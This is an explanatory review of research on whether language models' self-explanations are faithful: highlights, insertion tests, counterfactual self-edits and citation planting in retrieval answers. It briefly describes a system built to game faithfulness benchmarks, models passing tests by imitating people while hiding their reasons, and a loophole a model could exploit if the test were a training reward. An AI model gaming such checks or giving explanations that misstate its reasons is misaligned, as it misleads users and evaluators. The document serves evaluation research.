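### Against gradients, attention and human highlights

To get around this, Fayyaz and colleagues trained three small models on the tasks before testing their highlights. They included misclassified examples and based the number of words to mask on the number human annotators had marked. They measured the flip rate, the percentage of inputs for which masking changed the model's label. The table gives results for e-SNLI after training and for medical biographies, where the models had to identify a person's profession and already did well without extra training.

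| Task and model | Model's own words | Attention | Input×Gradient | Random words | Human-marked words | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 19 | 25 | 28 | 6 | 44 | 100 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 21 | 25 | 37 | 16 | 50 | 71 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 8B | 37 | 22 | 29 | 5 | 41 | 68 |
| e-SNLI, trained Mistral 7B | 16 | 44 | 41 | 27 | 50 | 69 |
| e-SNLI, trained Llama 2 7B | 33 | 31 | 46 | 27 | 50 | 57 |
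| e-SNLI, trained Llama 3 8B | 22 | 30 | 46 | 28 | 51 | 81 |

On e-SNLI, deleting the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named had less effect than deleting random words. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each word's numerical representation by the output's sensitivity to it, did much better for all three models. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that methods based on a model's internals are more faithful than asking the model.

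That conclusion is too general. The training taught the models to classify, and it may have made them worse at explaining. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama 3's highlights and human ones fell from 43% before training to 30% afterwards, close to the 27% that random words would have scored. Models also sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, so fewer words were masked. On the biographies, before any extra training, masking the words Llama 3 named had more effect than masking those chosen by Input×Gradient.

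The biographies also provide some evidence of redundancy outside invented leases. After training, masking the human-marked words changed Mistral's answer in 14% of cases, down from 44%, while masking everything still changed it in 85%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more cues and could rely on those left unmasked. If so, getting better at a task can lower a model's faithfulness score.

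Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found no consistent advantage for internal methods. They tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and on English news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. They compared the models' self-explanations with human highlights and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output score back through the network to the input words.

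They measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. On the English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately with people (0.53 to 0.60), and Mixtral agreed less (0.32 to 0.35). Llama 3.1 also stayed above 0.5 in Danish and Italian. Agreement on the news articles ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. LRP's agreement with people was close to zero in most settings.

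However, masking the words chosen by people, the models or LRP lowered the probability of the correct answer by similar amounts. The models' highlights were therefore more plausible than LRP's but about equally faithful. Randl and colleagues reached a compatible result with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, whose extracts correlated well with human judgement but did not always fully describe the models' decisions.

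Brandl and Eberle also noticed that LRP often gave its highest scores to words in the task instructions, such as the definition of a category. Masking words in the article cannot test the influence of those instructions. Similarly, the word "warning" in the tenant's question may affect the answer as much as anything in the lease, but a highlight confined to the lease could not show this.

### Highlights for an answer explained in English

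The tests so far used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are best treated as historical. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, May 2026) applied deletion to a practical question, though it also used two small models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It considers a company whose customers write in Hindi or Arabic and whose staff read the model's explanations in English.

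Banerjee and colleagues translated e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and a hate-speech dataset into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The model gave a label, copied evidence from the input and wrote an explanation. The researchers varied only the language of the explanation, and the evidence always stayed in the language of the input. Comprehensiveness was the share of labels that changed when they masked the evidence. Sufficiency was the share that stayed the same when they masked everything else. Higher scores were better on both.

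Asking for an English explanation lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.01. For Qwen on the Hindi version of e-SNLI, comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.46, although overlap with human highlights rose from 0.42 to 0.47. On Hindi fact-checking, comprehensiveness fell from 0.58 to 0.10.

In one Hindi example, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. Qwen had to judge whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it highlighted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its label. When it explained its answer in English, it highlighted only the rain, and masking that did not change the label. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English instruction leads the model to choose evidence that reads like a neat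 summary but has less influence on its decision.

A simpler cause may explain part of the shift. Qwen changed its e-SNLI label less often with English explanations than with Hindi ones, whichever part of the text was removed. With Hindi explanations, it changed the label in 72% of cases when the evidence was removed and 75% when everything else was removed. With English explanations, the figures were 46% and 61%. Changing the label less often would by itself lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency. But the drop was about twice as large for the evidence, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Masking random spans under both instructions would show how much of the shift this accounts for.

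The study also includes a highlight that matched the human annotation poorly but did well on the deletion test. Qwen had to check in Arabic whether a text supported the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. It highlighted only the words for "its capital is Cairo", while the human annotation also included the statement that Egypt is a country in North Africa, so the overlap score was 0.33. But when the researchers masked the phrase Qwen had highlighted, the label changed from "supports" to "not enough info", so comprehensiveness was 1.0.

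Qwen had almost certainly learned in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. It still changed its label, presumably because the task was to judge what the text supported. The tenant might likewise get an answer that depends more on the lease by asking "Does this lease state a notice period?" than by asking how much notice landlords must give.

### Is the model reacting to the gap?

Masked text looks unlike most of what a model saw in training, so the model may change its answer because the text is damaged, regardless of which words are missing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly this can distort the scores.

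Researchers added a second model to a film-review classifier to recognise whether an input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. For whole reviews, the system returned the classifier's usual output. It set the confidence in the predicted label to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for reviews without them. Comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for whole reviews had not changed. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the second model.

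We have no reason to think that ordinary models contain a detector like this. Hsia and colleagues built theirs to beat the test, and it shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words drove the answer. Still, the scores depend on how a model treats text that no user would submit.

Retraining the model on masked text would make such text familiar, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained model is no longer the one whose answers needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues instead added an instruction that the text might contain redactions, and confirmed that this hardly affected Llama 2 70B's accuracy. They also compared redactions made by a program with those the model wrote itself. The results were similar, so they argue that masking causes no problem, because a model's own writing should be familiar to it. This argument is weak because both versions contain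 the same markers, which could disrupt the model's answers in the same way.

Masking an equal number of random words is a better control. It does similar damage to the text, so any extra effect of masking the highlighted words must come from the choice of words. In the biographies, masking random words changed 5% to 16% of answers, while masking the words the models chose changed 19% to 37%, a difference that damage alone is unlikely to explain. On e-SNLI, masking random words changed about 27% of answers. Its examples average only 16 tokens in DeYoung and colleagues' version, so random masking will often hide a word that matters.

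### Length and the highest possible score

Longer highlights have an unfair advantage on both measures. A model that highlighted the whole lease would get the best possible score, because removing the highlight would leave nothing and keeping only the highlight would change nothing. Brandl and Eberle's models at first marked about 80% of the words in the review sentences, where people had marked about 30%. The researchers then set a maximum highlight length for each model based on the human highlights, but the models sometimes exceeded it.

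Madsen and colleagues saw something similar with counterfactual explanations. They asked Llama 2 70B to turn a scathing review of a film about Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible. The model replaced almost the entire text with praise. The new review was positive, so the explanation passed, but it did not show which of the original words had led to the negative verdict. Comparing highlights of equal length removes most of the advantage of selecting more text.

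A low score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried every single-word deletion in each of 1,000 short texts to find the most influential word. Deleting that word changed the model's answer in only 34% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If a one-word highlight changed 12% of the smaller model's answers, that would still be a poor result, but it would be about a third of the maximum.

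Fayyaz and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction, which subtracts the flip rate for random words from the rate for the highlight, then divides the result by the gap between the rates for random words and every word. For Llama 3 on the biographies, this gives (37 − 5) / (68 − 5), or about 51% of the possible improvement over chance. For the trained Llama 3 on e-SNLI, it gives (22 − 28) / (81 − 28), or about −11%. The correction is too strict, because masking every word removes far more text than any highlight. The right maximum is the flip rate for the best set of words of the same size as the highlight, but finding that set requires an enormous number of deletions.

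Human highlights are a convenient reference point, but not an upper bound. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that they do not necessarily score well on either comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and that the scores depend on the model. In every row of Fayyaz and colleagues' table, however, the words people marked had more effect than those chosen by any other method. When deleting the words people marked changes half of a model's answers, and deleting the words the model marked changes 22%, the model has clearly missed words that mattered more.

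### Reading a pass and a fail

If deleting a highlight changes the answer much more often than deleting the same amount of random text, some of the highlighted words affected the answer. For a single input, repeating the deletion a few times and comparing the results with those of several random deletions is enough. Passing this test does not show that every highlighted word mattered, or that the rest of the text did not.

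Passing the test also doesn't show that a model has any insight into its own processing. In Fayyaz and colleagues' study, highlights from annotators who knew nothing about the models passed more often than the models' own. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by imitating people both when it classifies and when it explains. Such a model's highlights would be right as long as it used the words a person would use, but wrong when it relied on something odd, such as a name in a job application, which is when readers most need accurate highlights.

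Good sufficiency is weaker evidence because it shows only that the highlighted text could have produced the answer. In the 24-hour lease, even a sentence about pets came fairly close to doing so. Good sufficiency becomes informative when the model cannot give the answer without the document.

When deleting the highlight does not change the answer, the model may have answered from memory, found the same information elsewhere in the text, or been insensitive to any deletion. Removing the whole document tests for memory, and removing every passage that repeats the highlight tests for redundancy. Masking everything on many inputs gives a rough idea of how readily the model changes its answers. If the answer stays the same without the highlight and every passage that repeats it, but changes when the whole document is removed, then the highlight left out text that was enough to produce the answer.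 The model may still have used the highlighted words along with that text.

A failed test also applies only to the prompt that produced the highlight. Madsen and colleagues accept that a different wording might have worked better, but they still consider it a serious problem if one ordinary wording leads to unfaithful explanations, because users take the explanation they get and do not try other wordings.

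## Editing the input to see whether the answer and the explanation change together

Deleting text damages a document, but a small edit can leave it readable. Researchers use such edits in two ways. Some insert a word or a hint and, when it changes the model's answer, check whether the explanation mentions it. Others ask the model for an edit that would change its answer, then give it the edited text to see whether the answer changes.

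### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

The insertion test comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used T5-base, a small Google model they had trained to answer questions and explain its answers. In one example, the model read about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and had to judge whether it followed that "A tall person in a suit" was present. It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable since the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

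For each input, the researchers tried 16 random adjectives or adverbs and 16 insertions from a second model trained to find edits that change the answer. An input counted as a failure if an insertion changed the answer and the explanation did not mention the inserted text. With the worst of four training set-ups, the failure rate reached 37% on e-SNLI, 52% on ComVE (deciding which of two sentences defies common sense) and 59% on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions.

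Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. More insertions could reveal more failures, and a pass would apply only to the words inserted. They also concede that an insertion might work indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. They think this is rare and that an explanation should mention the insertion even then.

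Larger models fail in the same way. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a text about an older man sweeping the ground while somebody entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the probability of "entailment" rose to 94%. The model now explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning "greyish". A human annotator would be unlikely to have marked that word either, so comparing the model's explanation with human highlights would not have exposed the omission.

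### Why mentioning everything should earn nothing

A model can always pass the original test by repeating its whole input in its explanation. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues showed that Llama 2 70B came close to doing this on ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions. Its explanations omitted an answer-changing word only 24% of the time, its best result on three datasets. But they repeated large parts of the question, and they mentioned words that hadn't changed the answer almost as often as words that had.

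A better test therefore also counts what happens when the insertion does not change the answer. Here are invented results for 100 insertions:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The original test uses only the top row and gives 15/20, or 75%. Phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the correlation between influence (whether the answer changed) and mention (whether the explanation includes the word). If a and b are the two counts in the top row, and c and d the two below them, then:

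φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In this example, φ = (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732, or about 0.58. A score of 1 would mean that the explanation mentioned exactly the words that changed the answer, and a score of 0 would mean that whether it mentioned a word was unrelated to whether that word changed the answer.

If the explanation mentions 90% of all insertions, whatever their effect, the counts become 18 and 2 in the top row and 72 and 8 below. The numerator is 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0, so φ is 0, although the original test would give 90%. If the explanation mentions every insertion, b and d are both 0, and the numerator is again 0. The denominator is then also 0, so φ is strictly undefined, because something that never varies cannot correlate with anything, but it is natural to score this case as 0 too. This loophole in the original test would matter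 a great deal if developers used the test as a training reward, because a model could learn to repeat its input.

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) of 2024 measures influence by how far the model's probabilities move. Siegel and colleagues had pointed out that a shift from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while the much larger shift from 1% to 49% does not. On the CCT, Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on e-SNLI but only 0.08 on ECQA, where it had scored best under the original Counterfactual Test. Phi-CCT simplifies the CCT by ignoring the size of the shift, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities are not available. It still accounts for 92% of the variation in CCT scores across models and settings, compared with 9% for the original test.

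Some scoring rules make a model look faithful even if its explanations never mention the edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies these tests to models that handle images. One of its scores subtracts points only when an edit changes the answer and the explanation omits the edit, but it averages over all the examples. If 14 of 1,000 edits change the answer, a model that never mentions the edits scores 98.6%. The paper acknowledges this problem and also reports how often explanations mention the edits that did change the answer.

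### Larger models and longer explanations

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues covered 75 models from 13 families, including commercial ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers tried 20,000 random adjectives and adverbs on each of three datasets, after using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to keep only the most natural-sounding 5%. Every measure of faithfulness rose with task accuracy, and larger models in a family generally did better than smaller ones.

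The length of the explanation complicates this picture. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got higher correlations when the researchers asked it to be concise than when they asked it to be comprehensive. This does not show that its short explanations were more informative. Most random words have no effect, and on ComVE only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. When influential words are so rare, the correlation heavily penalises an explanation for mentioning words that had no effect. Invented mention rates show how strong the penalty can be:

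| Explanation | Mentions the word when the answer changed | Mentions the word when it did not | φ if 14 in 1,000 insertions change the answer | φ if 500 in 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensive | 93% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The explanations in the last two columns are equally good, but the ranking reverses because the researcher inserted different words. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail and plot the two mention rates for each level. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if the model separates the two kinds of word perfectly. F-AUROC does not depend on how rare influential words are, and of the measures they tried, it was the most closely related to accuracy.

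It is less clear that larger models have more insight into their own decisions, because a model could do well on this test, as on Madsen and colleagues' deletion check, by imitating people. Siegel and colleagues note that imitation can work on tasks with one natural solution, such as theirs, so the results provide little evidence about a model that is hiding its reasons. The test also inserts only single adjectives and adverbs and, like single deletions, misses redundant reasons.

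Researchers can also insert a hint into the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, give the example of a model asked whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 3 or 6, with a note suggesting 3. They object that such tests catch only influences the researcher thought of in advance. They instead had models write other inputs that could have received the same explanation, and checked whether the model gave those inputs the same answer. Often it did not, and larger or more accurate models did no better.

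These results are compatible with those of Siegel and colleagues, because a model can get better at mentioning an influential word without giving enough information to determine its answer. For example, the explanation "The lease requires advance notice" mentions a clause that influenced the answer, but it would fit a lease requiring 24 hours' notice as well as one requiring 48.

### Asking the model for the edit

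In a different test, the model does the editing. It answers a question, then revises the input in a way meant to change its answer. Madsen and colleagues included this kind of revision, called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, among their checks. Anyone can test whether the answer does change by giving the edited text to the model in a new chat.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A man puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. The model correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first amount to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model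 answered 26 when given it in a new chat.

The new chat is essential. On school mathematics problems like this one, Gemma 2 27B reached the target answer in 6% of cases in a new chat, but in 85% when the earlier conversation was still visible. Since the solution to a mathematics problem should not depend on the earlier conversation, the model was probably repeating the target it had been given.

Success also varies greatly with the task. Randl and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make edits that would change its own verdict, and 94% of the edits worked on film reviews but only 29% on food recall notices. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 95% and 41%. On the recall notices, Llama often found the right word but replaced it with one that led to the same category, such as "E. coli" for "salmonella", which are both biological hazards. The Gemma models sometimes just put the word in bold. Randl and colleagues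 suspect that naming a target category in the prompt would have helped.

### Edits that work and edits that are small

A model can easily change its answer by editing the input if it may edit as much as it likes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured how much of each edit was unnecessary. They used questions with only two to four facts, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it has. They asked the model about every possible combination of facts (1,600 for houses), so they knew the smallest edit that would change its answer.

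To measure the size of an edit, they used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each fact as a share of its range and averages the shares. Suppose the model classifies a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet as too cheap, and that increasing the area to 5,000 square feet would be enough to change its answer. The area can range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this edit has a size of (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, the edit has a size of 0.64. The excess distance is the difference, 0.59.

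When asked only for an edit that would raise its verdict above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest possible house 46% of the time. From such an edit, an owner would learn only that o3 predicts a high price for a very large house. All of o3's edits worked on all three datasets, but their average excess distance was 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease predictions.

Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest edit that would work and explained how they would measure its size. The models now changed too little. On a dataset about income, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36% across the seven models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of o3's edits worked, though those that did were very close to the minimum. No model found the exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Neither more capable models nor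 models trained to reason at length showed a clear advantage.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the failed edits. The first was that the model's verdicts might be too unstable to predict, but when they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The second was that the models might be unable to calculate the distance, but in a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time, and two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 did so at least 98% of the time.

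A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model. It compared the sizes of possible edits correctly, but it treated the verdict as coming from an outside model that it could not consult, and never tried to predict its own answer. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that told it to do so, the share of edits that worked rose only from 21% to 23%. Thirty traces is a small sample, and written reasoning may leave out part of the computation, but the failed edits also suggest that the models were not predicting their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

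A program can get around this by testing candidate edits on the model and reporting what happened. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used repeated feedback of this kind and struck a better balance between making edits that worked and keeping them small. The resulting explanation may be good, but its accuracy comes from the testing rather than from the model's ability to explain its own behavior.

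### When the model lists the important words first

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model edited film reviews and e-SNLI texts to try to change its own answers. The flip rate, the share of edits that changed the answer, correlated strongly with model size (0.87) and was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. On film reviews, averaged over three ways of prompting, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest.

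One of the prompts bears directly on highlighting. The model first listed the words that had caused its answer, which amounts to an extractive self-rationale, and then edited the text by changing only words from that list. For the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", the example list is "dull, predictable, failed, engage". In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt produced the edits closest to the original text. Also in 15 of 20, it produced the largest share of changes to words that human annotators had marked. These are the figures for the largest model in each family:

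| Task and model | Flip rate, direct edit | Flip rate, words listed first | Changes on human-marked words, direct edit | Changes on human-marked words, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 89% | 44% | 58% |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 83% | 54% | 60% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 87% | 49% | 53% |
| e-SNLI, Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 92% | 49% | 51% |

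The danger is clearest in Qwen's edits to film reviews, where listing the words first made the edits smaller and more like what a person would choose, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. Someone judging the edits by eye would have preferred the method that changed fewer answers. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first improves how explanations look but makes them less faithful, because the edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the decision.

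The paper's own results support a weaker conclusion. Compared with asking directly for an edit, listing the words first lowered the flip rate in 9 of the 20 combinations and raised it in 11. The average was slightly higher (63% against 62%), and only the three largest Qwen models showed a consistent drop. A third method, which kept the original question and answer in the conversation while the model wrote its edit, averaged 65% and had a higher flip rate than the word list in 13 combinations. The abstract more accurately states that listing the words does not consistently improve faithfulness.

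Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had run a similar test in 2025 on seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Having the model name the important parts first lowered the share of edits that worked in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it in 11. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell from 90% to 47% on decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The two studies give no reason to expect a model to explain itself better when it has to highlight first, and some reason to expect it to do worse.

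A lower flip rate may mean that the model listed the wrong words, but it may also mean that the model listed the right words and changed too little. It was allowed to change only those words, and as few of them as possible. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could have the model edit randomly chosen words under the same limit, or mask the listed words and see whether the answer changes.

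### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were much better at changing their own answers, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from greater ability, but the two groups measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues counted an edit as faithful if it changed the answer, and measured its size by how much of the original text survived. They did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, and they explicitly do not claim to have found it. The models Mayne and colleagues tested also changed their answers very reliably when there was no limit on how much they could edit.

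The models also overlap very little in size. Much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues report comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Mayne and colleagues tested none below 27 billion. In the direct-edit condition on film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. The gain of 12 points per doubling cannot continue for models that already succeed 94% of the time.

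Answers about film reviews are also easy to change. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the verdict of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed with general knowledge of reviews. Finding the exact floor area at which a model would change its own verdict on a house takes much more specific knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their decisions. But part of their case is that larger models more often edit the words people marked, which measures plausibility. The results would fit equally well if larger models were just better at reading and editing.

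### From edits to highlights

Most insertion tests score free-text explanations, but researchers could easily adapt them by inserting a passage and checking whether the highlight covers it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that searching an explanation for the inserted word misses synonyms and counts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention. Checking highlights would avoid both problems. However, if the model highlights whole sentences, the test should insert whole sentences too, because a highlight on the sentence about the greyish building would cover "greyish" without showing that the word mattered.

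One sentence to insert in the tenant's lease might be "In furnished flats, the landlord must give 48 hours' notice before entering for repairs." If the tenant has said the flat is furnished and the answer changes to 48 hours, the highlight should include the new sentence. A second insertion might be "The landlord repaints the hallway every five years." If the answer stays the same, the highlight should omit it. Many such pairs would give the four counts for φ, and asking for highlights of one, two and three sentences would give the points for F-AUROC.

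Self-generated edits are harder to turn into highlights, because an edit can change the answer by adding new evidence, so its location doesn't necessarily show where the original answer came from. If the model replaced the ban on pets in sentence four with "The landlord must give 48 hours' notice before any repair visit", its answer might well change, even though sentence four had nothing to do with the original answer.

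Randl and colleagues dealt with this by treating the words a model had changed as a highlight of the original text and masking them, which adds no new evidence. For Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, the most influential words in film reviews were the ones the model had changed and the ones people had marked. The phrases the models named when asked directly had less influence. On the food recalls, the words Llama changed also had a strong influence, even though most of its edits had failed to change the category. The words the Gemma models changed were among the least influential.

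## How models choose which passage to cite

Researchers can also study how a model picks its citations by inserting text into its input. In a planting test, they get a cited answer from the model, copy a few words of that answer into a passage it did not cite, and ask the same question again. The original source stays in the input and still supports the answer. If the model now cites the altered passage, a few matching words were enough to get it cited.

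Wallat and colleagues based the test on the requirement that adding irrelevant documents should not change what the model cites for an answer if the answer stays the same.

### Planting words for Command R+

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer, and a search program supplied five short passages for each. Following Cohere's template, the model predicted which passages were relevant and which it would cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations. As with GopherCite, the model chose its evidence after it had already written an answer.

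One of the questions was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*:

1. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added that passage to the input.
3. They asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

The Nixon passage contains the actor's name but says nothing about the film. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study, give these counts:

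| Passage that received the words | Tests | Original statement came back | Model cited the planted passage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

These shares exclude tests in which the original statement did not reappear, because there was no citation to compare. With those tests included, the shares would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

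Up to 57% of planted phrases drew a citation in a test designed to draw one. The paper's conclusion describes this accurately as up to 57% of insertions, but the abstract presents it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which the experiment did not measure. Citations in ordinary use could be unfaithful more often or less often than that.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the model had cited a planted passage, they gave it that passage alone. It produced the original statement again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had one or all of the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim.

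### What the model cites without the planted words

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, published in September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control with no planted words. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to answer only from five numbered passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters.

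Researchers asked Qwen who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

To score each test, a program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks which passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan then subtract:

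attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For related passages that the model had not cited, the result on Natural Questions was 52/371 − 0/371, or 14.0%. The second count had to be zero because the researchers chose only passages that the model's original answer did not cite. Removing the four words restored the original input exactly, and the model repeated that answer because it always picked its most probable next token.

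The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, two other datasets based on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, it was 2.9% (25 of 864). RAGTruth also has longer answers, so Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains the lower rate.

Subtracting the citation rate without planting makes the biggest difference when the planted passage was already a source for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 in its first sentence and passage 4 in its second, and the researchers copy words from the first sentence into passage 4. On Natural Questions, the new answer cites passage 4 at least once in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. Without planting, the model cites it in all 69, because the researchers selected passages it had already cited. The attributable rate is therefore 84% − 100%, or −16 percentage points. Across the four datasets, the raw rate is 79% to 90%, and without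 the subtraction it could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of bad citing.

A fairer count asks whether the model cites passage 4 for the sentence that supplied the words. That gives 9/69 − 0/69, or 13.0%.

In the random-passage test, the researchers had replaced a whole passage with one from another question, so the control needed new runs. On HAGRID, the model cited the foreign passage in 37 of 433 cases with the planted words and in 4 without them, so the planted words accounted for 33 citations, or 7.6% of cases. Across all datasets, the models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases without the planted words.

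The control for related passages is weaker than its row of zeros suggests. It compares planting four words with making no edit, so it cannot separate the effect of matching words from the effect of any change to the passage. The negative rates show that small edits can also remove citations, since the planted passage lost a citation it already had in 10% to 21% of those tests. A better control would append four words from an unrelated answer. The rarity of citations to foreign passages suggests that this would not lower the 14% much, but related passages may be easier to get cited.

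Planted words drew the citation in about one test in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and one in eleven on QAMPARI. Khan and Bhuyan's summary that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions also overstates what was found. The rate may differ in ordinary documents, where nobody plants words, although related passages often share wording by chance.

### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

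The new control can't explain the gap, because it did not lower the 14% figure. The 100% control is also no reason to doubt the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported. They counted citations attached to the planted statement, so the comparable figure for Qwen is 13.0%.

Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Counting every test lowers the Command R+ figure from 57% to 39%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every test because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so a reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself.

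The number of passages each model could cite probably matters more. Command R+ cited an average of three of its five passages for each statement, so it could add the planted passage without dropping another, as it did with the Nixon speech. Qwen could cite only one, so it had to drop the original source to cite the planted passage.

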